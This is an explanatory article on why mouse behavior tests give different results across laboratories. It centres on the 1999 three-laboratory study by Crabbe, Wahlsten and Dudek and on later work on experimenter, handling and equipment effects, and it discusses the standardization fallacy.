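# Cross-laboratory inconsistency in mouse behavior and the standardization fallacy

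## Why do laboratories standardize tests of mouse behavior?

Mouse behavioral genetics is the study of how genes influence mouse behavior, such as how much mice explore, how readily they venture into exposed places, how quickly they learn and how much alcohol they drink. Researchers give short tests to lines of mice that differ genetically in known ways. They usually standardize their experiments by holding the animals, housing and test conditions constant within each one. In 1999, three laboratories with matched equipment and procedures found that some differences between strains still depended on which laboratory did the testing. In 2000, the animal welfare researcher Hanno Würbel argued that strict standardization can make results less general, a mistake he called the standardization fallacy. There were nevertheless serious arguments for standardization, and it remains the usual way to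 run an animal experiment.

### Inbred strains and knockout mice

An inbred strain is a line of mice bred brother to sister until its members are almost genetically identical. The nomenclature rules published by Mouse Genome Informatics, the main public database of mouse genetics, require at least 20 consecutive generations of this breeding. By then, the two copies of a gene that a mouse inherits from its parents are the same about 99% of the time. Two common strains, C57BL/6 and DBA/2, appear often in this literature. Laboratories in Canada and Israel can order the same strain from the same supplier and work with, for most purposes, the same genotype (the animal's genetic makeup). They can also compare their results with those obtained from that strain decades earlier.

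Mice of one strain and sex share their genes, so if they score differently, the cause must be their environment, accidents of development or the measurement. Mice of different strains also differ in their genes. The neuroscientist John Crabbe (2004) writes in *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior* that differences between strains are evidence of genetic influence when they exceed the variability within strains. In the oldest example, studied since the 1950s, C57BL mice prefer a solution of alcohol to plain water, DBA mice hardly touch it, and many other strains fall in between. If a comparison of many strains shows that those that score high on one task also score high on another, the two behaviors probably share some of their genes.

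Researchers can ask a narrower question with a knockout mouse, because it differs from its comparison group in a single gene. According to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, researchers disable the gene in stem cells from an early mouse embryo, inject the altered cells into other embryos, and implant these in a female. The pups have a mix of altered and normal tissue, so researchers must breed them further to get mice in which both copies of the gene are disabled throughout the body. If these mice then behave differently from unaltered mice of the same strain, the missing gene is the likely reason. The first reports of mice with such targeted changes appeared in 1989, and by 2007 scientists had modified over 10,000 genes, about half of a mouse's genes, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007).

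Much of the interest in mouse behavior comes from medicine. Alcohol and drug abuse, depression and schizophrenia all have a genetic component, usually involving many genes with small effects, and geneticists hoped to use mice to find those genes and so identify targets for treatment. But the people who made the new mutants often lacked expertise in testing behavior. The University at Albany's *Multi-Center Trial of a Standardized Battery of Tests of Mouse Behavior*, the project site of the 1999 study, reports that scientists with little experience of mouse behavior often did the testing, and that many protocols were unique to one laboratory. It also reports that the same knockout could have dramatically different effects on behavior in different background strains. In an extreme case, a mutation that was nearly harmless in one strain was lethal in another.

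### What the tests measure

The first of four tests that recur in this report is the open field, an empty walled box. In a typical example, from *Exploring Refinement Strategies for Single Housing of Male C57BL/6JRj Mice* (2021), each mouse spent ten minutes in a box 60 centimeters square while a camera tracked its path. Researchers read the total distance as a measure of activity and time in the center, away from the walls, as a sign of low anxiety.

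The elevated plus maze is a raised platform shaped like a plus sign, with walls around two of its four arms. Walf and Frye (2007), in *The use of the elevated plus maze*, explain that the maze sets a mouse's urge to explore against its fear of heights and open spaces. Researchers usually measure how long the mouse spends on the open arms in five minutes and interpret more time as less anxiety.

In a water maze, a mouse swims in a pool until it finds a platform it can climb onto. The score is the time it takes or the distance it swims, and a decrease over repeated trials counts as learning. If the platform is hidden just below the surface, the mouse has to find it using landmarks in the room, so the test measures spatial memory.

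The alcohol preference test is the simplest of the four. The mouse has two bottles in its cage, one with water and one with dilute alcohol, and the score is how much it drinks from the alcohol bottle, often as a share of everything it drinks.

Except perhaps in the last case, the score is only an indirect measure of the trait, as with anxiety, which nobody observes directly in a mouse. The best argument for the plus maze is that drugs that relieve anxiety increase the time mice spend on the open arms, and drugs that provoke anxiety reduce it. The scores also change easily. In Walf and Frye's laboratory, female mice without ovaries spent about 5 seconds on the open arms, while similar mice given the hormone estradiol spent about 35. Light level, time of day and earlier handling can also alter the result, so Walf and Frye insist that every animal in an experiment have the same experience before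 and during the test.

### The textbook case for standardization

That advice is the first of the two textbook reasons in practical form: standardization reduces variation within an experiment. Some basic statistics show what this is worth. Suppose that 16 mice of one strain cover 40 meters on average in an open field. The standard deviation describes how widely the individual mice scatter around that average; let it be 8 meters. The standard error describes how far the average itself would typically stray if one repeated the experiment with new mice under the same conditions. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of animals, here 8 divided by 4, or 2 meters. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side, from 36 to 44. One can take it as a range of plausible values for the true average. The exact meaning, as NC3Rs' *Colony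 management glossary* gives it, is that in the long run 95% of intervals constructed in this way contain the true average. (NC3Rs is the UK's national center for replacing, refining and reducing the use of animals in research.)

Suppose the experimenter reduces the scatter by using mice of one age and testing them all at the same hour, and the standard deviation falls from 8 to 4. Four mice then give the same standard error of 2 that used to take sixteen. Very small groups bring problems of their own, so the reduction is somewhat smaller in practice, but halving the scatter still cuts the number of animals needed to about a quarter. Alternatively, the experimenter can keep all sixteen mice and detect a smaller effect, which mattered greatly to a field searching for genes with small effects. Using fewer mice also matters ethically, since a standard principle of animal research is to use as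 few animals as the question allows. *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy and reduce animal use* (2020) describes the recommended ideal as fixing the procedures, the environment and the genetic background and, where possible, testing all the animals within one day.

Standardization can also protect internal validity, which is the degree to which a difference inside an experiment really comes from the thing the experimenter varied. If all the mice of strain A have their test in the morning and all those of strain B in the afternoon, a difference between them might be an effect of the hour. Testing everyone at the same hour removes that explanation. (So does testing half of each strain at each hour.)

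The second textbook reason for standardization is to reduce variation between experiments. If two laboratories fix the same conditions, the argument goes, their results should agree. This is replicability, meaning how far a new experiment with new data gives the same result, though many of the mouse papers call it reproducibility. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), who criticize standardization, report in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* that textbooks and courses in laboratory animal science recommend it as a guarantee of both precision and reproducibility. Regulations on animal use also rest on this assumption. They require scientists to avoid duplicating earlier experiments unnecessarily, which, as Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) point out in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*,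 makes sense only if a result from one laboratory would hold in another.

By the 1990s, laboratories working with supposedly the same mutant or inbred lines fairly often got conflicting results, and researchers looked to standardization for the solution, as *Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies With Laboratory Mice* (2022) recounts. Participants at a meeting that the MacArthur Foundation convened in June 1995 agreed that the field needed standard testing protocols. They also wanted norms (typical scores for the common strains) against which anyone could compare an altered mouse.

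The first reason is stronger than the second. It follows almost directly from the formula for the standard error, and a single laboratory can act on it alone. The second reason requires harmonization, the use of the same protocol in several laboratories. Because no two laboratories can match everything, it also requires that the remaining differences not distort the comparison of strains. Whether they do depends on the kind of difference.

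### Laboratory effects and strain-by-laboratory interactions

An invented example makes the distinction clear. Three laboratories measure how many meters mice of strains A and B travel in an open field.

| Laboratory | Strain A | Strain B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Y | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Z | 30 | 35 | −5 |

Mice of both strains travel 10 meters farther in Y than in X, perhaps because Y has a larger box. This is a laboratory effect, a shift that changes the scores of all strains by the same amount. Strain A is therefore still more active than B by 20 meters in Y. In Z, the A mice travel 10 meters less than in X and the B mice 15 meters more, so B is now the more active strain. This change in the difference between strains from one laboratory to another is called a strain-by-laboratory interaction, or in some sources a genotype-by-laboratory interaction.

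The reason why only the interaction threatens a claim about strains comes out if one writes each strain's average as a sum:

average score = overall average + strain term + laboratory term + interaction term

Chance variation among the mice also affects the result. When a researcher subtracts B from A within one laboratory, the laboratory term cancels because it is the same for both. The interaction terms remain because each is specific to one strain in one laboratory. Jaljuli, Kafkafi and colleagues (2023) build on this point in *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved*, and add that isolating the interaction takes data from several laboratories. The staff of X see a difference of 20 meters, but they cannot tell from their own data how much of it comes from the strains in general and how much from the way the strains behave in X in particular.

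Testing more mice would not help either. With 16 mice per strain and a standard deviation of 8 meters in every group, the standard error of each difference in the table is about 2.8 meters, and that of the change from X to Z is 4 meters. The change of 25 meters is far too large to attribute to chance, and testing a hundred more animals in Z would only make its estimate of −5 meters more precise. Interactions vary in degree, though. If the difference in Z had shrunk to 8 meters instead of reversing, the results would still have supported the claim that A is more active, but not the claim about how much.

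Laboratory effects can distort a comparison between two strains unless both are tested in the same laboratory. If strain A is tested in laboratory Z and strain B in laboratory Y, the difference between them disappears, since both travel 30 meters. Careful experimenters therefore test a control group alongside the mutants. The same problem affects the published norms that participants in the 1995 meeting had in mind, because a norm from one laboratory is a safe standard for another only if the laboratory effect is small or known.

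A reaction norm is the range of outcomes that one genotype produces over a range of environments. It can be drawn as a line on a graph, with the environments along the bottom and the trait up the side. Across laboratories X, Y and Z, the line for strain A runs through 40, 50 and 30, and the line for strain B runs through 20, 30 and 35. The lines are parallel between X and Y, which indicates a pure laboratory effect, but they cross between Y and Z. Neither line is flat, although the mice within each strain have practically the same genes. *Nomenclature of Inbred Mice*, from the mouse supplier The Jackson Laboratory, notes that diet and environment easily influence some traits of an inbred strain.

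If X and Z were real laboratories, neither need have made a mistake, and each result could have perfect internal validity. X's result would lack external validity, which is how far a result holds under conditions other than those of the test, and a failed replication in Z would be the first sign of this. Biologists had good reason to expect such cases. The University at Albany site lists as a general principle of the field that a mutation's effect on behavior will depend to some extent on the environment. Yet in practice many researchers assumed that laboratories differed only as X and Y do. The University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour* page, from one of the three laboratories in the 1999 study, describes this belief as "sometimes taken on faith". Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999) tested it in *Genetics of mouse behavior*.

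## What happened when three laboratories ran the same tests on the same mouse strains?

Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek knew the problem from their own work. Crabbe's laboratory had reported that a low dose of alcohol made C57BL/6 mice slightly more active, while Dudek's laboratory found no such effect. Such conflicts were hard to interpret because laboratories differed in their apparatus, procedures, staff, rooms and animal care, and earlier studies could not separate the effect of the test from that of the surroundings. Repeating a test in several laboratories usually settles such a dispute eventually, but according to *Genetics of mouse behavior*, knockout mice were often so scarce that only one laboratory described their behavior, using whatever tests it had.

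The three researchers therefore removed every difference they could between their laboratories and looked at what was left. "We chose to test environment by trying to make it go away," Crabbe said in a press release from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA, 2000), whose Portland hospital housed his research center. Each researcher could reliably reproduce strain differences in their own laboratory. Crabbe later described their main question as whether this reliability predicted agreement between laboratories.

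### The mice and the tests

The laboratories were Dudek's in Albany, New York; Wahlsten's in Edmonton, Alberta; and Crabbe's in Portland, Oregon. Each tested the same eight genotypes. Six were inbred strains: A/J, BALB/cByJ, C57BL/6J, DBA/2J and two closely related lines, 129/Sv-ter and 129/SvEvTac. The seventh, B6D2F2, comes from crossing C57BL/6J with DBA/2J mice and then interbreeding the offspring, so its members differ genetically from one another. The eighth was a knockout mouse without the 5-HT1B receptor, one of the proteins through which serotonin acts on nerve cells. Ordinary 129/Sv-ter mice served as its controls.

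The researchers planned to test 128 mice in each laboratory, 16 of each genotype. Each group of 16 was split evenly by sex, and each sex was split evenly between locally bred mice and mice from a supplier, which made four mice for every combination of genotype, sex, origin and laboratory. The researchers calculated that 16 mice per genotype and laboratory would give them a 90% chance of detecting a modest strain-by-laboratory interaction at a P value below 0.01. (The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) They tested 379 of the planned 384 mice.

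Crabbe and his colleagues compared locally bred mice with shipped mice because many researchers believed that the stress of shipping made purchased mice behave differently. The team could find no data for or against this belief. All three laboratories received breeding stock in early December 1997 and paired the animals on January 13, 1998. A second batch of mice, matched in age to the pups, arrived in mid-March and had five weeks to settle in. Testing began on April 20, between 8:30 and 9:00 a.m. local time, when the mice were 77 days old. Each laboratory tested its mice in two groups, one week apart.

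Every mouse took the same tests in the same order:

| Day | Test | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open field | 15 minutes in a dark box 40 centimeters square, with automatic recording |
| 2 | Elevated plus maze | 5 minutes, on videotape |
| 3 | Rotating rod | 10 trials of balancing on a rod that speeds up from 0 to 100 turns per minute |
| 4 | Water maze | 8 trials of swimming to a visible platform |
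| 5 | Open field after cocaine | Repeat of day 1, straight after an injection of 20 milligrams per kilogram |
| Second week | Alcohol preference | 4 days of free choice between tap water and 6% alcohol |

The mice could see the platform in this study's water maze, so the test measured how quickly they learned to escape and required little spatial memory.

Matching the laboratories took several hundred emails. Wahlsten built the plus mazes and water mazes for all three sites, and one manufacturer supplied the open field monitors. The laboratories used the same brand of food, the same bedding and the same light cycle, and they changed cages and weighed the mice on the same days. They kept four or five mice to a cage, weaned pups at 21 days, and picked up the animals with gloved hands, not forceps. Two of the researchers normally tested mice during the light phase and the third during the dark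 phase, so the third switched for this study. They could not match the tap water, air, humidity, room layout, or batches of cocaine and alcohol. Only Portland had to keep filters over its cages. Each laboratory had its own people run the tests.

The rotating-rod test, one of the six, failed. Shortly before the start, the researchers noticed that the surfaces of their rods differed, so Crabbe decided to cover them all with sandpaper. A mouse is supposed to keep stepping as the rod turns beneath it, but on sandpaper many mice gripped the rod and rode around, staying on for 30 to 70 seconds instead of the usual 5 to 20. C57BL/6J mice often did this and DBA/2J mice rarely did, so the score did not measure the same thing in every strain, even though all the rods now had the same surface. The laboratories also differed in how often they recorded this behavior, from 11% to 29% of trials. The researchers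 left the data out of the paper as uninterpretable, according to the supplementary notes on the University at Albany site.

### How large were the differences?

The researchers used analysis of variance, a method that divides the variation in scores into parts associated with genotype, laboratory, sex, origin and their interactions. What remains is the scatter among mice of the same kind in the same conditions. They reported the size of each effect as partial omega squared:

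partial omega squared = variance from the effect ÷ (variance from the effect + remaining scatter)

It runs from 0 to 1. A value of .600 for genotype means that differences between genotypes produced 1.5 times as much variance as the remaining scatter (.600 ÷ .400 = 1.5). *Demystifying Omega Squared* (Kroes and Finley, 2023) explains that the averages of several groups always differ a little by chance, even if the factor has no effect. An older measure, eta squared, counts those chance differences as part of the effect, while omega squared largely corrects for them. Each value in the table below has its own denominator, so the values in a row are not shares of the same total.

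| Measure | Genotype | Laboratory | Strain-by-laboratory interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field, distance | .600 | .157 | .059 |
| Open field, vertical movements | .788 | .281 | not significant |
| Extra distance after cocaine | .338 | .053 | .086 |
| Plus maze, arm entries | .385 | .327 | .210 |
| Plus maze, time in open arms | .082 | .212 | .066 |
| Water maze, time to escape | .221 | not significant | not significant |
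| Alcohol consumed | .483 | not significant | not significant |
| Body weight | .408 | .204 | .071 |

"Not significant" here means a P value above 0.01, which does not prove there was no effect. According to the supplementary notes, the number of mice limited the study's power to detect modest interactions.

Five of the seven behavioral measures had a laboratory effect. Vertical movements, which count how often a mouse rears up, came closest to a pure laboratory effect, with no detectable interaction between strain and laboratory. For distance traveled, the interaction was detectable but small compared with the genetic differences. When both values are converted to multiples of the remaining scatter and their square roots are taken, a strain's typical departure from its expected score in a given laboratory was about a fifth as large as a strain's typical distance from the overall average.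 The ratio was about two thirds for arm entries and about nine tenths for time in the open arms. Strain differences in open-arm time measured in one laboratory would therefore reflect how the strains behaved in that particular laboratory nearly as much as how they differ in general.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the researchers had run 56 significance tests in the table without correcting for the number of tests. With enough tests, some will reach significance by chance. The researchers replied that they cared mainly about a dozen or so tests of interaction, and that many of the others tested strain differences that nobody doubted. The objection does not threaten the main result. With a threshold of 0.01 and seven behavioral measures, the expected number of significant interactions by chance is 0.07, and there were four. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and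 Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022), which retells the study as a warning about generalizing, gives a P value below 0.00001 for the interaction in arm entries. That value is still below 0.001 when multiplied by 56 to correct for the number of tests.

Shipping had almost no effect. Only the water maze showed a difference between local and shipped mice, and it was tiny (.026). Some mice had a short truck journey to Albany, while others spent two days in transit to Edmonton. However, all of them had five weeks to recover before testing, so the result doesn't justify testing mice as soon as they arrive.

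### Where the laboratories agreed and disagreed

In the open field, A/J mice moved little and C57BL/6J mice moved a lot in every laboratory. Mice in Edmonton were more active on average than those at the other two sites. The 129/SvEvTac mice were very inactive in Albany compared with those at the other sites. In Portland, cocaine made the B6D2F2 mice much more active and hardly affected the A/J mice, but neither genotype stood out in this way in the other two laboratories. The three genotypes of 129 origin responded unusually strongly to cocaine in Edmonton.

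All the strains spent more time on the open arms of the plus maze in Edmonton, which is usually interpreted as a sign of lower anxiety. Mice in Portland spent less time on the open arms, especially the A/J, BALB/cByJ and B6D2F2 mice. Someone comparing the anxiety of two strains could have reached a different estimate in Portland than in Edmonton, even with identical mazes built by the same person.

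For alcohol drinking, by contrast, all three laboratories found the familiar pattern in which C57BL/6J mice drink a lot and DBA/2J mice almost nothing, and females drank somewhat more than males. Neither the laboratory nor any interaction had a detectable effect. *Genetics of mouse behavior* notes that this test, unlike the others, lasted for days, took place in the home cage and involved hardly any handling. These differences could plausibly explain the agreement, but the study had only one test of this kind, and the trait it measured also has a large and well-known genetic component.

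### The knockout mice

A typical study of a new knockout compares knockout mice with controls in one laboratory. The multi-laboratory study included three such comparisons, one per site, with 16 mice lacking the 5-HT1B receptor and 16 controls in each.

In the open field, the knockouts were more active than the controls in Albany and especially in Portland (P = 0.002), but the groups did not differ in Edmonton. On the plus maze, the knockouts made considerably more arm entries than the controls in Portland (P = 0.02) and tended to make fewer in Albany, and there was again no difference in Edmonton. Working alone, the Portland team could have cited both tests as evidence that mice without the receptor are more active, while the Edmonton team could have concluded from equally careful work that the receptor does not affect activity. The Albany team would have had conflicting results from the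 two tests.

These comparisons are less secure than the overall result. The plus maze difference in Portland does not meet the 0.01 threshold the researchers set for their main analysis. The interaction tests in the table cover all eight genotypes at once, so a significant interaction does not establish that this particular pair behaved differently across laboratories. The knockouts are best taken as an example of how a single laboratory could reach a wrong conclusion.

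The results for alcohol drinking were stranger. In 1996 Crabbe and several colleagues had reported that the same knockouts drank much more alcohol than 129/Sv-ter controls, and they had since obtained that result four more times. In 1998 none of the three laboratories found it, including Portland, where it was first observed. The researchers offered two possible explanations. The stem cells used to make the knockout came from a slightly different 129 line, so the knockout and control colonies may have inherited different versions of other genes, which could have become fixed in one colony or the other over the years. Those genes would have to change the effect of the missing receptor very strongly. The other possibility was that something had changed unnoticed in Portland, such as the staff who cared for the animals.

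The three laboratories thus agreed with one another in the spring of 1998 but disagreed with a result that one of them had repeatedly obtained before. Simultaneous testing could not have revealed this, because the change happened over time. The excellent agreement on alcohol in the table therefore applies only to the differences among these eight genotypes that year.

### How stable were the scores within one laboratory?

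Before blaming the laboratories for a disagreement, one would like to know how well each laboratory agreed with itself. The two groups of mice tested a week apart made a rough check possible. For each site, the researchers averaged the scores of each strain in the first group and again in the second, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 means that the strains fell into exactly the same pattern both times, and 0 means that the first set of averages was no guide to the second. (Edmonton had to test six mice late, in a third small group, which the researchers added to the second.)

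Locomotion in an open field was about as stable as body weight, which does not depend on how a test goes. The correlations at the three sites were .97, .74 and .87 for locomotion and .83, .74 and .90 for weight. For time in the open arms, they were only .32, .52 and .26. Each correlation is imprecise because it comes from just eight strains. The 95% confidence interval around .52, for instance, extends from about −.3 to .9. But all three open-arm correlations are low, and no laboratory was generally better or worse than the others.

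Low stability makes it harder to compare laboratories by eye. Suppose two laboratories had the same true strain differences. Standard reliability formulas, applied to these figures and adjusted for the full groups of 16 mice, predict that their strain averages would correlate at about 0.9 for locomotion but only about 0.5 for time in the open arms. On a graph of open-arm time, several strains would rank differently in the two laboratories by chance alone.

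The analysis of variance takes this into account, because it compares the changes in strain differences with the scatter among similar mice. The interaction in open-arm time passed that test. The researchers also looked for interactions between strain and testing week and found no strong ones. The laboratory therefore probably did change the strain differences on this measure. It is much less certain which strains were responsible, and the three that the paper singles out in Portland deserve little weight.

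The recording method may have added to the inconsistency. A machine tracked the mice in the open field, but people scored the plus maze from tape. The researchers call tape scoring "a markedly inferior method" in the University at Albany's *Highlights of Lessons from the Multi-Center Standardization Trial*, a slide from their presentation.

Noisy data can also make it harder to detect a disagreement between laboratories. Results from the water maze looked consistent, but the researchers had to leave out the A/J mice, most of which hugged the wall and never found the platform. They also used only the first four of the eight trials, because the mice had mostly stopped improving after the third. They said this made the measure less reliable and the tests less sensitive. The agreement on the water maze is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement on alcohol, for which the genetic differences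 were large and clear.

### The authors' two readings

*Genetics of mouse behavior* offers an optimistic and a cautious interpretation of the results. The optimistic one is that genotype mattered for every behavior, familiar strain differences reappeared, and very large differences between strains are robust enough that the laboratory is unlikely to change them much. Strains that were active in their first five minutes in the open field also made many arm entries on the plus maze, with a correlation of .91. This is good evidence that a strain's activity in unfamiliar places is consistent from one apparatus to another. The paper also infers consistency between laboratories, but the correlation is weaker evidence for that because it was calculated from scores averaged over the three sites.

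In support of the optimistic reading, Crabbe and his colleagues write that genotype accounted for 30 to 80% of the total variability in all the behaviors, but their own table does not support this. Five of the seven genotype values for behavior lie between .338 and .788, but the value for the water maze is .221 and that for time in the open arms is .082. The laboratory mattered more than the genotype for open-arm time, an exception that Crabbe acknowledged in his later account. The values are also not shares of the total variability, because partial omega squared leaves the other factors out of the denominator. For alcohol, the table gives .483 for genotype and .451 for all the factors together, which would be impossible if both were shares of the same total. Later papers, such as *Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity* (2015), nevertheless repeat the figure of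 30 to 80% without the exceptions.

Smaller genetic effects, which the authors expected to be typical of knockouts, call for more caution. If the laboratory can change the difference between two groups by 5 units, a difference of 40 will remain largely intact, but a difference of 4 can disappear or reverse. The authors concluded that researchers should not uncritically attribute a behavioral difference to the gene they have disabled. The study included only one knockout, so it does not show how often such mistakes happen.

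Both readings fit the data, although the size of the genetic effect is an imperfect guide to which one applies. Genotype had a slightly larger effect on arm entries than on the response to cocaine (.385 against .338), but the interaction between genotype and laboratory was more than twice as large for arm entries (.210 against .086). A researcher who finds a fairly large strain difference would still need to know whether that measure gives similar results in other laboratories.

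The authors recommended that researchers first try to replicate small effects in their own laboratory and then, if possible, test the same genotypes in several laboratories and with several tests of the same trait. Replication within one laboratory can weed out chance results, but it cannot reveal an interaction between genotype and laboratory.

The researchers were unsure whether standard tests would make results much more replicable, and they doubted that behavioral scientists could agree on which tests to adopt. They also warned that settling early on a few approved tests might hide interesting interactions.

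### What the study could not establish

The study had no comparison group of laboratories that kept their usual equipment and habits. It therefore shows that differences remained after thorough matching, but not whether matching had reduced, increased or not affected them. This gap matters for how Würbel used the results a year later. Judging whether standardization failed requires comparing the results with what would have happened without it, rather than with perfect agreement.

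Three laboratories are also too few to describe laboratories in general. The researchers used their own laboratories rather than a random sample, so in statistical terms the laboratory was a fixed factor. Kroes and Finley point out that conclusions about a fixed factor should be limited to the conditions used. The values in the table therefore apply only to Albany, Edmonton and Portland. Another three sites might have agreed better or worse, and estimating the typical size of the interaction required later studies with more laboratories.

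All the mice went through the battery once, in one season and in the same order. If Edmonton's mice were unusually active that April, the data cannot show whether they would also have been unusually active in October. The data also cannot show whether the mice would have behaved differently in tests later in the week if they had not already been through the earlier ones.

The largest gap in the findings is why the laboratories' results differed, though the researchers could make some explanations less likely. Edmonton had obtained its cocaine from a different source, but a stronger batch should have affected every genotype, and only the 129 group responded markedly. This argument is good but not conclusive, because strains can differ in how steeply they respond to a higher dose. Shipping made almost no difference. Body weight also varied by laboratory, and its strain-by-laboratory interaction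 (.071) was about as large as that for open-arm time. The way a test was run can hardly explain variation in weight, so some of the relevant differences probably lay in how the animals lived.

The remaining possible causes were the conditions the laboratories had failed to match. Edmonton differed from Portland in its water, air, rooms and staff at the same time, so no analysis of these data can separate their effects. The experimenters were an obvious possible cause, and later work on a different test strengthened Crabbe's suspicion of them. The Edmonton experimenter was so allergic to mice that they wore a respirator for every test. The mice may have reacted to the sight or sound of it, to the experimenter's partly masked scent, or not at all. Nobody in Albany or Portland wore one, so the study can't separate any effect of the respirator from the effects of Edmonton's other differences.

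## What differs between laboratories that could change how mice behave?

Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek never identified why their laboratories got different results. Researchers have since examined several possible causes, including who tests the mice, how people handle them, the equipment, where the mice grew up and their gut microbes. A factor can explain why laboratories disagree about how strains differ only if it varies between laboratories and affects some strains more than others. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers varied a factor deliberately, because in ordinary laboratory records each factor tends to change along with several others.

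### The experimenter

Work from the pain researcher Jeffrey Mogil's laboratory strengthened Crabbe's suspicion of the experimenters. In the laboratory's standard test, an experimenter lets a mouse crawl into a pocket of cloth and cardboard, dips half of its tail into water at 49°C and times how long the mouse takes to pull it out. Chesler (2002), in *Use of Inbred Strains for the Study of Individual Differences in Pain*, assembled the laboratory's records from 1993 to 2001, in which 11 people had tested 8,034 mice of 40 genotypes. Chesler analyzed them with a regression tree, a method that repeatedly splits the data in two, each time using the factor that best separates high scores from low ones. One can then rank the factors by how much variation their splits remove.

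The team then ran a balanced experiment on a single day in May 2001. Two experimenters tested 192 new mice from three strains. Each experimenter tested equal numbers of mice of every strain and sex, in the morning and in the afternoon, and in each position in a cage's testing order.

| Factor | Importance in the archive (highest = 100) | Share of variation in the balanced experiment |
|---|---|---|
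| Experimenter | 100 | 34.0% |
| Genotype | 78.0 | 27.0% |
| Season | 35.8 | not varied |
| Mice per cage | 20.4 | not varied |
| Time of day | 17.4 | 3.4% |
| Sex of the mouse | 14.6 | 0.4% |
| Humidity | 12.0 | not varied |
| Order within the cage | 8.7 | 2.8% |

The archive alone would be weak evidence, because two people had tested three quarters of the mice and not everyone had tested every strain. A factor's rank also depended on how Chesler grouped the data. For example, the number of mice per cage dropped from fourth place to seventh when the analysis used two cage categories instead of seven. When the team tested that factor directly by housing 96 mice in twos or fours, it had no detectable effect.

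The experimenter effect held up much better. Mice took an average of 3.4 seconds to respond when tested by Mogil and 2.1 seconds when tested by Sonya Wilson, a graduate student he had trained. That gap is as large as the one between the most and least sensitive of the three strains. The two experimenters' results differed even though everyone in the laboratory had learned the test from one of them and had to produce consistent scores in the expected range before their data counted.

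Most of this was a shift in all scores. The strain-by-experimenter interaction made up 5.3% of the variation, compared with 34% for the experimenter alone, but it was still too large to attribute to chance. By the calculation used above for the 1999 data, a strain's score with a given experimenter typically differed from its expected score by about 40% as much as a strain typically differed from the overall average. That ratio falls between the 1999 results for distance traveled and for arm entries.

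Part of that interaction may come from measuring response times in seconds. If every strain took 60% longer to respond with Mogil, the slower strains would gain more seconds than the faster ones, and this would appear as an interaction. Chesler also fitted a model to data from 1,772 of the archived mice using logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. The strain-by-experimenter interaction remained, although those data were not balanced.

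The figure for all interactions between genes and environment combined is less reliable. Chesler puts it at 15% of the variation, but this is a sum of many small terms, and chance variation among the mice would alone produce a sum of about 8.5%. *Identification and ranking of genetic and laboratory environment factors* (Chesler, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) gives 18%, apparently because it also includes the terms that involve the sex of the mice.

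The tail test also gives the experimenter an unusually large role, since the same person holds the mouse and works the stopwatch. One would expect less influence on an open field test that a machine records. Nigri, Åhlgren and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies*, used a wider set of tests and separated the person from the building. A 25-year-old woman and a 49-year-old man each tested C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice in both Zurich and Helsinki, with 24 mice for every combination of person and place. (The trial in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* had several experimenters in each laboratory.)

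Both the experimenter and the location changed the size of some strain differences but did not change the direction of the conclusions. Anxiety and activity scores were more sensitive to the experimenter than motor performance was. In both cities, the female experimenter found that DBA/2J mice followed a more crooked path through the open field, and the male experimenter found that they rested more. Neither detected the other's finding in either city. With 12 mice per strain, a real difference can easily miss significance by chance, so these examples are only suggestive. Each combination of experimenter and location also had its own batch of mice, so a peculiarity of one batch could be mistaken for an effect of the experimenter or the location. The consistent direction of the conclusions is also less reassuring because the researchers had chosen two strains well known to behave differently.

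### The experimenter's sex

Mogil's team could not tell what it is about a person that affects a mouse. In *Influences of laboratory environment on behavior*, Chesler, Wilson and Lariviere (2002) report that the differences between experimenters did not correlate with their age, sex or experience, and suspect that some people's handling was more stressful. With only 11 experimenters, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect of sex.

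Twelve years later, the same laboratory found that the sex of a person in the room can affect how much pain rodents show. Robert Sorge and his colleagues injected rodents with an inflammatory substance while a man or a woman was present. The animals showed less pain in front of the man, according to the review *Behavior Testing in Rodents*. A woman wearing a T-shirt that a man had worn had the same effect, so the cause was probably his smell. Levels of the stress hormone corticosterone rose about as much as after 15 minutes of restraint, and this kind of stress can suppress pain.

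According to Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents*, male guinea pigs, rats, cats and dogs also caused the reaction, but the tested animal's own male cage mates did not. The team also saw the effect in the open field test, and collaborators in Sweden reproduced some of the experiments. The evidence that the smell causes the reaction is strong because the researchers varied the smell separately from the person. However, they showed a shift in scores, which need not alter a comparison between strains.

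In 2024, Zumbusch, McEachern and colleagues published an analysis of two other pain tests on 8,150 mice, all from Mogil's laboratory in Montreal over 20 years. Before any injury, mice tolerated 7.7% more pressure and 9.4% more time under a heat lamp when the tester was a man. The gap between Mogil and Wilson in 2001 was in the same direction but over 60%, so Mogil's sex probably explains only a small part of it.

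In the pressure test, the difference between male and female mice also depended on the tester's sex. With female testers, male mice were more sensitive than female mice (0.70 against 0.77 grams). The heat test showed no such interaction. The data come from records, not a trial, and particular testers had worked mainly with particular strains, so the result is more a reason to look for such interactions in other comparisons than proof of one.

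### Handling and equipment

The way people handle mice can change their test scores. In *Taming anxiety in laboratory mice* (2010), Jane Hurst and Rebecca West found that mice lifted by the tail behaved more anxiously on the plus maze than those carried in a tunnel or on open hands. Chesler notes that tail-withdrawal times can differ greatly depending on whether the mouse sits in a plastic chamber or a cloth pocket. Neither result establishes that handling changes the differences between strains. The shared protocol of 1999 removed the coarse differences in method, but a written protocol has less control over how firmly someone grips a mouse or how long they take to catch it.

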